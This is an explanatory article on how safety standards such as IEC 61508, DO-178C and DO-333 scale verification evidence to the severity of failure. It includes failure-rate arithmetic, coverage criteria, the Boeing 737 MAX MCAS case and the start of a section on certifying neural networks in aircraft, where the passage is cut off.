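# Verifying AI systems in safety-critical uses: why the evidence required follows the cost of failure

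## How safety standards decide how much proof to demand

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, infusion pumps, the shutdown systems of chemical plants, and any AI component built into one of these. Before such a system goes into service, its maker must produce evidence that it is safe enough, and a regulator or independent assessor must accept that evidence. The evidentiary burden is the amount, kind and independence of the evidence required.

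Published standards set how much proof is required in each industry. They differ considerably in detail, and many of their central ideas are older than modern machine learning, but they all require more proof when a failure could do more harm.

### The basic terms

A specification is a written statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to check against. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specification is the right one. Suppose a specification requires a landing aid to report the runway's position to within five metres in daylight. Engineers could verify that the aid does this and still have a dangerous product, because the specification doesn't cover runways closed for repairs. Engineers can't eliminate such gaps entirely. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, which follows the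 definitions in the industrial standard IEC 61508, treats what software is "intended to do" as partly informal. Engineers capture as much of it as they can in the written requirements.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and its severity is how bad the worst credible effect would be. The hazard classification records this severity and determines the assurance level, which is how rigorous the maker's work must be. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL) A to E, with A the strictest, and industrial plants use safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Cars and medical devices have their own grades.

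### From a possible failure to a list of evidence

Aviation has the most explicit version of the procedure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how the maker of a large airplane can show that its onboard systems are safe. It is not legally binding, and a maker may propose another method.

An airplane's maker begins with a functional hazard assessment, which lists what each system does for the airplane and what would happen if that function stopped or went wrong. The FAA wants this assessment early in the design. At the level of the whole airplane, the list of failures does not depend on how engineers implement the functions. "Both pilots see the wrong altitude" goes on the list whether the altitude comes from a mechanical gauge, ordinary code or a neural network.

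Each failure then goes into one of five classes, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", by its effect on the airplane, the crew and other people. Bad weather or a critical phase of flight can raise a failure's class, while a second system that does the same job, or a crew with time to notice and respond, can lower it. The class doesn't depend on whether the law requires the equipment. A mandatory transponder may have only minor failures, while an optional autopilot may have catastrophic ones.

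A failure's severity class limits how often the failure may happen. It also determines how rigorous development assurance must be, which is the planned work of finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Makers of simple equipment can find these mistakes by testing it exhaustively. For integrated systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can list all the states, and it allows disciplined development as a substitute.

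The evidence the maker submits also depends on the class of failure. For a minor failure, an appraisal of the design and its installation is usually enough. For a major one, the good service record of a similar system is often enough. A hazardous or catastrophic failure normally needs a detailed analysis that uses numbers as well as engineering judgment. In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however improbable that fault is.

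Once the limit on a system's probability of failure is set, a more complicated system needs more analysis to show that it meets the limit, but its complexity does not change the limit. Some complicated systems also fail in simple ways. The FAA gives the example of a device that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be intricate, but its failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and missing predictions.

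### The numbers

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic safety systems in general, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) limit failures in two ways. For a safety function that works continuously or very often, each level limits dangerous failures per hour. For one that acts only in an emergency, such as an automatic shutdown, each level limits the probability that it fails when needed. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide from an industry group called the 61508 Association, also expresses the second limit as a risk reduction. For example, a shutdown system that fails one time in 500 makes the accident 500 times rarer.

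| Grade | What the grade stands for | Tolerable failures per hour | Tolerable failures per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | – |
| Aviation: hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | – |
| Aviation: major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | – |
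| Aviation: minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less | – |
| SIL 4 | Risk reduction of 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | Risk reduction of 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | Risk reduction of 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | Risk reduction of 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

The aviation rates are averages per flight hour. The levels in the two schemes don't correspond one to one, because an aviation class describes an effect, while a SIL describes how much protection a particular plant needs. *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a note from the industrial controls maker Omron, bases a shutdown system's SIL on how often the emergency arises and how often an accident would be tolerable. If the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously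 once in ten years, and the plant can tolerate one burst in 20,000 years, the shutdown system may fail in one emergency out of 2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. If the same vessel were on an empty site where a burst would hurt nobody, the tolerable burst rate would be higher and the SIL lower. Analysts who lack these figures can use a qualitative method instead, such as the IEC's event severity matrix.

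Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure comes from rough estimates. According to the FAA, British regulators derived it in the 1960s and after, in their work on Concorde. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a limit of one in ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which makes 10⁻⁹ each. The FAA has kept the number because the safety record under it has been acceptable, but cautions that it is not a target for accident rates.

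Even so, the number is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that it gives a critical system about a one-in-ten chance of ever failing catastrophically in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airplane has many such systems, so a much looser figure would be hard to defend.

### Why the burden should follow the cost of failure

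A short calculation supports the rule. Suppose each use of a system brings a benefit *B*, a failure causes a loss *L*, and the probability of failure per use is *p*. The system is worth using only if *pL* < *B*, or *p* < *B*/*L*. With the benefit fixed, the tolerable probability of failure is proportional to 1/*L*, so it becomes a thousand times smaller when the loss is a thousand times larger.

Checking is also worth more when failure costs more. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the system is worse than its maker believes, and that its true failure probability *r* is high enough for the expected loss *rL* to exceed the benefit *B* of using it. A review that would catch this with probability *s* saves, on average, *qs*(*rL* − *B*) per planned use. When *L* is large, that saving grows roughly in proportion to *L*. A review that would waste money on a music recommender can therefore be worth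 its cost for an autopilot, even if engineers have the same doubts about both.

English law applies a similar test. Ladkin (2008) describes how Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a system's makers have reduced its risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This judgment involves weighing the cost of another precaution against the risk it would remove.

Real standards follow the arithmetic only loosely. The aviation ceilings drop by a factor of 100 from each class to the next, but no measurement of how much worse a hazardous failure is than a major one supports so exact a figure. Failures that kill two people and failures that kill three hundred fall into the same top class, although a strict 1/*L* rule would set their ceilings 150 times apart. The ban on single faults applies whatever the probability, so it is not an expected-loss rule. It makes more sense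 as protection against a bad estimate of *p*.

### A low failure rate, and confidence in it

The more severe a failure would be, the lower the failure rate a standard permits and the more confidence it requires in the estimate of that rate. When the permitted rate is very low, even a small chance of a bad estimate is a serious problem. Suppose an analysis concludes that a system fails once in a billion hours, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is mistaken and the true rate is one failure in 100,000 hours. The average rate is then about 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times the permitted rate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

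*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts by observing that intensive, expensive analyses of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong", and adds that human wickedness is not the reason.

Even for ordinary hardware, the figures depend on the assumptions. The 61508 Association works through an example of a system that protects a pipeline or vessel from excess pressure. The system has three pressure sensors, two of which must agree, a logic unit, and two shutoff valves, either of which is enough on its own. A first calculation gives a risk reduction of 777. A larger allowance for faults that affect several sensors or input modules at once lowers it to 717. The yearly test also misses some faults, including about 15 percent of those at the valves, and accounting for these lowers the figure to 295. The system stays within SIL 2 throughout, but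 its calculated risk reduction falls by more than half even though its components are the same.

The FAA generally regards a calculation alone as insufficient to show that a failure is "extremely improbable", its term for the highest probability it allows for a catastrophic failure. It also matters who checks the system. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of a new edition of IEC 61508, adds minimum levels of independence for those who verify, validate and audit a system.

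### How far testing can go

The most direct evidence of a low failure rate would be a long run without any failures. How long? Assume that failures arrive independently at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The chance of getting through *T* hours without one is e^(−*pT*). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the test has to be long enough that a system failing at rate *p* would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. Setting e^(−*pT*) = 0.05 gives

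*T* = ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3/*p*.

For a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours, the test takes 3,000 hours, or about four months on one unit. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, it takes 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years on one unit or 340 years on a thousand units running continuously. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate per hour. The rule is lenient because it assumes that test conditions match real use, that somebody notices every failure, and that nobody changes the software during the test.

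Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this case at NASA for a slightly different target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that the first failure would take, on average, over a million years to appear with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units.

Butler and Finelli also examined possible shortcuts, one of which is to extrapolate. Programmers test, fix the bug they find, and test again, and a "reliability growth model" projects the falling failure rate into the future. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to published data on six programs. To reach the target, the programmers would have had to find between 9 and 58 bugs, depending on the program. The later bugs show up so rarely that finding the last one alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of running.

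Another shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs, provided their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A better experiment could not justify relying on redundancy at failure rates of 10⁻⁹, because measuring how often versions fail together at such rates takes as long as testing the whole system.

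Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day in normal use and a test bench can process ten a second, testing could reach the NASA target in 1.3 years. Flight controls already receive ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so the same test bench would save little time.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. Under their model, an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for some time without failure should give even odds that it will run for as long again. Even odds of a billion more hours without failure therefore require watching a billion hours first. An observer who already has strong reasons to trust the program can expect longer, but that confidence comes mostly from those reasons, not from the test. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and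 tests for a thousand has to believe in the million more or less from the start.

Some of that trust might come from a good development method. By a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, a method that has succeeded on all *n* of its past projects has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding on the next. Ten perfect projects therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure on the eleventh. Combining a good method with long testing helps, but by much less than the several orders of magnitude that are missing. Their argument shows that testing cannot establish that aircraft software meets the required reliability, not that the software is unsafe.

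According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while another part of the same standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions whether software needs such high reliability, but agrees that tests cannot establish a low enough bound on the failure rate for avionics.

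One of two practical responses is to arrange the surroundings so that the software does not need to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Under the 3/*p* rule, the software must handle 30,000 emergencies without failure to demonstrate that rate, and a test team can simulate that many. Separate safety equipment has to supply the rest of the protection.

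The other response is to ask for different kinds of evidence. The aircraft software standard DO-178C does this by giving developers more objectives to meet as the level rises, rather than setting a failure rate for software. The strongest kind of evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property for every input in a stated range, including cases that no test would reach. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical uses require formal verification, and that it is workable only when engineers design the system with proof in mind. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which can be wrong.

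Structured testing deliberately selects its cases, for example to exercise every requirement or every branch of the code. The result measures coverage but does not give a failure rate. Both methods require a written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as the weather, light, speeds, and types of runway or road. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). Neither the proof nor the tests support any claim about the system outside that domain.

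### One classifier, two uses

If a photographer sorts 10,000 pictures with an image classifier that recognises runways and gets 999 images out of 1,000 right, about ten pictures will end up in the wrong folder. Aviation standards would classify this failure as having no safety effect and set no limit on how often it may happen. The photographer can find out whether the classifier is good enough by trying it.

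Now an aircraft maker uses the same classifier, with every weight unchanged, to find the runway for automatic landings in fog. If it reports the runway in the wrong place and nothing else catches the error, the airplane may hit the ground beside the runway, which is a catastrophic failure. For failures that matter only in one phase of flight, the FAA applies the ceiling to each flight without averaging over the hours of cruise, so the limit is about one such failure in a billion landings. At ten images a second, the last minute of an approach has 600 images. If any one wrong answer could cause the crash, the classifier could make only about one error in 600 billion images. It makes one in a thousand, and even a model a thousand times more accurate would have an error rate 600,000 times too high.

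Competent engineers would not build the landing system that way, and the ban on single faults would rule it out. The maker would combine many images, compare the result with radio guidance and add an independent check that can abandon the landing. Or the maker could give the classifier a smaller job, such as outlining the runway on a screen in clear weather for pilots who can see it through the window. That might lower the severity of a failure to major or minor, which would reduce the evidence required. All of these measures change what an error can lead to without requiring a better model.

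The maker enters a function, its possible failures and their effects, and gets back a ceiling and an assurance level. Model capability is not an input. A more capable model may make the evidence easier to produce, but the standard requires the same evidence for it as for a weak one. The coming third edition of IEC 61508 follows this pattern. Its final vote closed in November 2026, and the 2010 edition stands until the new one is published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. According to IEC (2026), the new scope includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, and the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance.

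Whether capability should be an input is a harder question. The procedure works only if someone can say in advance what the system is for and list the ways it can fail. That is possible for a runway detector, but much less clearly so for a model that can take on thousands of tasks, some of which its maker never thought of. The newer rules for general-purpose AI start from capability thresholds for roughly that reason. But a capability score doesn't account for where a model is installed, which is the only difference between the two uses of the classifier.

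## Aircraft software: what DO-178C adds at each level

Aircraft makers use DO-178C to turn a hazard classification into work for programmers. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published the standard in 2011. It sets objectives, which are things a developer must show about the requirements, design, code and tests. A maker may propose another method, but if it chooses DO-178C, it has to follow all of it. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, calls for developers to meet every objective that applies at the software's level.

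### What each level adds

The level of each piece of software depends on the worst failure it could contribute to. Some objectives require independence, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines as a check by someone who did not produce the item. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, a maker of testing tools. Other tallies list about three fewer independent checks at each level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Structural coverage |
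|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

At level D, the developer has to show that the top-level software requirements are right and that the finished program meets them, but doesn't have to examine the program's internals. Level C adds 36 objectives, most of which cover those internals. The developer writes detailed requirements for each part, reviews the design and code against them, and tests the parts as well as the whole. Level B adds seven objectives. One is a stricter measure of testing, and the other six are reviews of whether the requirements, design and code suit the target computer and are clear enough to verify. Level A adds two: the strictest measure of testing and a check of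 any machine code the compiler produced that has no counterpart in the source.

Nobody derived the number of objectives from a failure rate, and it rises unevenly while the permitted failure rate drops a hundredfold at a time. The number more than doubles from level D to level C but barely grows from B to A. Level A mostly adds independence, requiring a second person to check 12 more objectives than at level B. That may well be the most valuable addition, since people tend to overlook their own mistakes.

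### From a requirement to a test

Suppose an airplane has to warn its pilots when they descend too low with the landing gear up. The software requirement might be to sound a warning when either main gear leg is not locked down and the altitude is below 500 feet. More detailed requirements then specify which sensors to read, how often, and what to do if the altitude signal drops out, and a programmer writes code to meet them. The developer records links in both directions between each requirement and the code that implements it. These links help the developer find missing functions, as well as code that no requirement calls for. Such code may do something nobody asked for, so the developer has to remove it or account for it.

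Testers write their tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would tend to confirm whatever the programmer wrote. The tests use both normal values and abnormal ones, such as an altitude of minus 3,000 feet. The testers then measure structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests exercised. If a stretch of code never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

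In the landing gear example, let A mean that the left leg is not locked down, B that the right leg is not locked down, and C that the altitude is below 500 feet. The program sounds the warning if (A or B) and C.

Level C requires statement coverage, meaning that every statement runs at least once. One test is enough here, because any test that sounds the warning runs every line. Level B also requires decision coverage, so the whole expression must be true at least once and false at least once, which takes two tests. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, a worked example from the tool vendor Verifysoft, sets all three conditions to true and then all three to false. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", and the airplane would then give no warning with only one leg up.

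Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain for both developers and certifiers. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests do this:

| Test | A | B | C | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | sounds |
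| 2 | false | false | true | silent |
| 3 | false | true | true | sounds |
| 4 | true | false | false | silent |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the warning changes, so A independently affects the warning. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 for C. Test 1 also catches the mistaken "and".

The full truth table for a decision with three conditions has eight rows. For *n* independent conditions, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while the full table needs 2*ⁿ*. A decision with twenty conditions therefore takes about 21 tests instead of about a million. NASA's software handbook accepts MC/DC where the full table is impractical, but advises engineers to simplify the requirement first if they can.

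Running fewer tests can miss errors. Suppose the programmer wrote an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the two legs is up. The program would pass all four tests but stay silent in the most dangerous case, when both legs are up. A sensible tester would try that case anyway because it follows from the requirement, but MC/DC doesn't require it. Structural coverage also can't reveal a condition that everybody forgot, and it is nearly useless for a neural network, whose code has so few branches that a handful of inputs covers all of it.

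### Proof in place of tests

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal verification. It covers three families of methods, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems. In deductive proof, an engineer states what a piece of code must achieve, and a tool tries to prove that it does. In model checking, a tool searches the states that a model of the system can reach, looking for one that breaks a rule. Abstract interpretation analyzes ranges of values instead of single ones. It overestimates the values each variable could hold, so if none of them causes an error, no real input will. The overestimate can also cause false alarms about values that never occur, which engineers have to investigate.

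DO-333 requires the developer to show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property could be false. A sound method can still raise a false alarm or fail to reach a result. The developer must also justify the assumptions behind each proof, for example that a sensor's reading always stays within a certain range.

A developer may use a sound method to prove that code meets its detailed requirements instead of testing it on sample inputs. *Relation to safety standards*, by the analysis-tool vendor AbsInt, lists other properties that developers verify under DO-178C: worst-case running time, stack memory use, and the absence of errors such as division by zero.

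When proof replaces unit tests, there are no test runs on which to measure coverage, so DO-333 substitutes four other objectives. The developer must show that the analysis covers each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that data do not flow between parts of the program in unintended ways, and that all the code serves a purpose. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the proven property still holds after compilation. Some tests on the real computer are still necessary because a proof about code does not cover hardware faults.

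A proof tool can have bugs too. Another companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool when nobody separately checks its output. Qualification is again stricter when a bug could do more harm. A tool that generates level A code needs the strictest of five grades of qualification, because a bug in it could put an error into the airplane. A tool that can miss errors but not introduce them needs the fourth grade if the developer relies on it to skip other checks on level A or B software, and usually the fifth otherwise. According to NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies*, formal methods tools had rarely gone through qualification, so between 2014 and 2016 the agency paid for trial qualifications of two, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk. It also paid for one of Kind 2, a model checker.

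Airbus was using formal tools before the supplement was published. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes how the company has built them into its development of flight software since 2001. According to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Airbus used an analyser called Caveat to prove properties of significant portions of the A380's flight control and guidance unit.

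Previously, engineers had tested each small function on selected inputs and compared the results with its detailed requirements. With Caveat, they wrote those requirements as logical conditions on the function's inputs and outputs, and the tool tried to prove that every permitted input led to a correct output. For that code, the proofs replaced the unit tests. Airbus also used static analysis to calculate upper limits on running time and stack memory, since the longest running time seen in testing may not be the longest possible. The company also had a commercial motive, because verification accounts for more than half the cost of developing avionics software.

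DO-178C and DO-333 allow all this but don't require any of it, even at level A. IEC 61508 goes further by recommending formal methods at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommending them at SIL 4, where developers must justify leaving them out. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation by the supplement's drafters, lists IEC 61508's recognition of formal methods among the reasons for writing the supplement.

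### From good development to one in a billion

None of the 71 objectives measures a failure rate. The FAA reportedly does not believe that anyone can reliably calculate one for software, and it applies the figure of 10⁻⁹ only to hardware. This account is second-hand. It comes from a mailing-list message, *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (Thomas, 2015), which quotes Mike Ellims, who had discussed the matter with the heads of an FAA certification panel.

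Although the calculation leaves software out, the software must still add almost nothing to the permitted rate. The 3/*p* rule shows that this can't feasibly be tested directly. Why, then, should more reviews and more thorough testing justify the claim?

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give an answer that Robin Bloomfield, another researcher in software safety, has also worked on. They argue that good development gives people reason to believe that the software has no faults at all of a kind that could cause the failure in question. Software without such faults will never fail in that way, however long it runs. Let *p*ₙf be the probability that the software is free of them, and *p*F|f the probability that it fails on any one flight if it is not. The probability of getting through *n* flights without a failure is then

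*p*ₛᵣᵥ(*n*) = *p*ₙf + (1 − *p*ₙf)(1 − *p*F|f)*ⁿ*.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, while the first stays the same. Airbus A320s had already made over 62 million flights when the paper appeared, so 100 million is a realistic lifetime total for a type of airplane. If its software were certain to have a fault that causes a failure once in ten million flights, the chance of completing 100 million flights without a failure would be about 1 in 22,000. If engineers can justifiably be 99 percent sure that the software has no such fault, that chance is at least 99 percent, however often the fault would cause failures if they are wrong.

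A finished program either has faults or doesn't, so it may seem strange to give a probability that it has none. Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, interprets this probability as a frequency. It is the share of fault-free programs among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same job, with the same amount of checking.

A regulator still has to worry about the other one percent, and failure-free flights help with that. Suppose the airplane makes 1,000 test flights without a failure, and then ten airplanes make five flights a day each for six months, which is about 9,000 more. With *p*ₙf at 0.99, the chance of a failure during those six months is at most about 0.7 percent. A frequent fault would probably have appeared in the test flights, and a very rare one would probably not appear in the next 9,000, so the worst case is a fault of intermediate frequency. If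 no failure occurs, the regulator then has 10,000 failure-free flights as evidence for the next period, when the fleet is larger. Rushby and colleagues think certification already works this way in practice, since regulators never have evidence for an airplane's whole lifetime when they approve it and need only enough for the next period.

Bishop reaches a similar conclusion by considering repairs. If engineers correct each fault after it first causes a failure, and few failures lead to accidents, the expected number of accidents has an upper limit. This reasoning depends on engineers understanding the first failure and correcting the fault before it causes another.

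A development method would need 98 past projects without a fault to justify a *p*ₙf of 0.99, under the formula Littlewood and Strigini use for track records. Rushby and colleagues give no measured value for any level of DO-178C. They propose asking certifiers questions such as how many out of 100 systems that met the standard's objectives for detailed requirements would ever fail because those requirements were wrong. They also suggest counting the systems in service that have never failed. In a set of slides, *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini put the objective counts beside the target failure rates and ask how one leads to the other. It is hard to see how two extra objectives and a dozen more independent checks could make a failure a hundred times less likely, although they could plausibly make a fault somewhat less likely.

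Service records provide little evidence on whether more objectives produce fewer faults. If the standard works, software at levels A and B hardly ever fails, so there are too few failures to compare. Software at different levels also does different jobs, which makes any difference in failure rates hard to attribute to the standard. The good safety record of airliners is consistent with more objectives producing fewer faults, but it would also be consistent with level B being good enough for all software.

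The formula also depends on what counts as a fault. The argument protects passengers only if faults include wrong requirements as well as wrong code. But DO-178C starts from the requirements and software level supplied by the system's designers, and most of its objectives concern whether the software follows from them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed within five months of each other after a flight control function repeatedly pushed their noses down. The function largely did what its requirements specified, but Boeing had misjudged how serious a failure of the function would be.

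The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted when a single sensor showed that the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still read high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds. MCAS was simple software by modern standards and used no machine learning.

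On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few. All 189 people on board died. Another crew had encountered the same fault on the airplane's previous flight and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. In March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, and all 157 people on board died.

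*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Its engineers considered MCAS activating by mistake and moving the stabilizer as far as it could, and classed this failure as major in normal flight, two grades below catastrophic. They assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls, re-trim immediately and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

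Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop. A faulty sensor also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, but Boeing did not simulate any of those warnings. The accident crews had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of these at once, and the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for the effect on them.

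The FAA and nine other aviation authorities also examined the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes a second classification, hazardous, for flight conditions that airplanes seldom enter. The limit for that class was 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failure by a 10⁻³ probability that the airplane would be in those conditions, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ was enough to meet the limit. The reviewers objected that the 10⁻³ figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this purpose.

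Boeing also changed MCAS during development. According to the Indonesian accident report, as described in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), it raised the limit on each stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, far above the figure in the original safety assessment. The NTSB reports that pilots tried a revised version in a simulator in 2016 and that Boeing kept the classification. But the Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirlineRatings, found that these tests had not included the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. Boeing had reasoned that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. The international reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C of its requirements, which covered only high speeds, although the airplane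 entered service with Revision E.

If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single faults causing such failures would have prohibited a design in which one bad sensor could trigger it. The Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, point out that classing the failure as major did not require Boeing to analyse it more rigorously.

More software verification would probably not have prevented the crashes. MC/DC tests would have confirmed that MCAS moved the nose down when its sensor read high, as designed, and a formal proof would have confirmed this for every input. An assurance level is based on a hazard classification, so if the classification is wrong, the level can be wrong too. The alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors did depart from Boeing's intention, since it worked only on airplanes whose airlines had chosen an optional gauge. But most of the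 changes the FAA required concerned the design, the sensors and the demands on the crew.

Neither Boeing's hazard assessments nor FAA oversight corrected the classification. The international reviewers had the impression that Boeing used the assessments to document a design it had already chosen, when the assessments should have shaped the design. Outside scrutiny was also weak. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, while the Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself but later delegated it to that unit. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer design.

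The FAA (2020) let the MAX return to service after a review of more than 22 months. Boeing's new software compares both sensors before MCAS can act. It allows one activation each time the angle of attack rises too high and limits the stabilizer's movement so that the pilots can still control the airplane with the column. A separate monitor compares the flight control computers and stops incorrect stabilizer commands. The sensor alert now works on every MAX, and Boeing also revised pilot procedures and training. The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure no longer depend on how quickly the pilots carry out an emergency procedure. It checked the new software against DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, so the main improvement was in what the software was required to do.

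Boeing also combined its safety analysis of MCAS and the connected systems in one document, where the FAA could follow a failure from one system to another. In the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), an independent board describes having Boeing explain how its hazard assessments for the whole airplane and for each system fitted together. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond quickly, and that the FAA develop better ways to test such assumptions. An industry working group was still reviewing such recommendations in GAMA (2023), a General Aviation Manufacturers Association report that covers crew assumptions and pilot response times.

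Classification still involves judgment. During the redesign, some foreign authorities suggested letting pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. The airplane needed a way to silence the warning only if a false warning was classified as a hazardous failure rather than a major one. The FAA classified it as major, based on simulator flights by FAA and Boeing pilots, the service history of the older 737, and tests in which airline crews faced failures without instructions on how to respond. The independent board found no objective evidence for the higher class. The FAA's evidence was much better than what Boeing had used for MCAS, but the airline tests involved only four crews, and thousands of pilots fly the airplane.

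## Neural networks in aircraft: the first approvals and the ceiling on criticality

DO-178C assumes that programmers write code to implement requirements, but they don't write a neural network's behaviour that way. The network's code does simple arithmetic on its inputs, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which the code multiplies those inputs. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The FAA has agreed with one company on how to show that a network is acceptable for a minor function, but the industry has no agreed method for a network whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

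### Why tracing and coverage stop working

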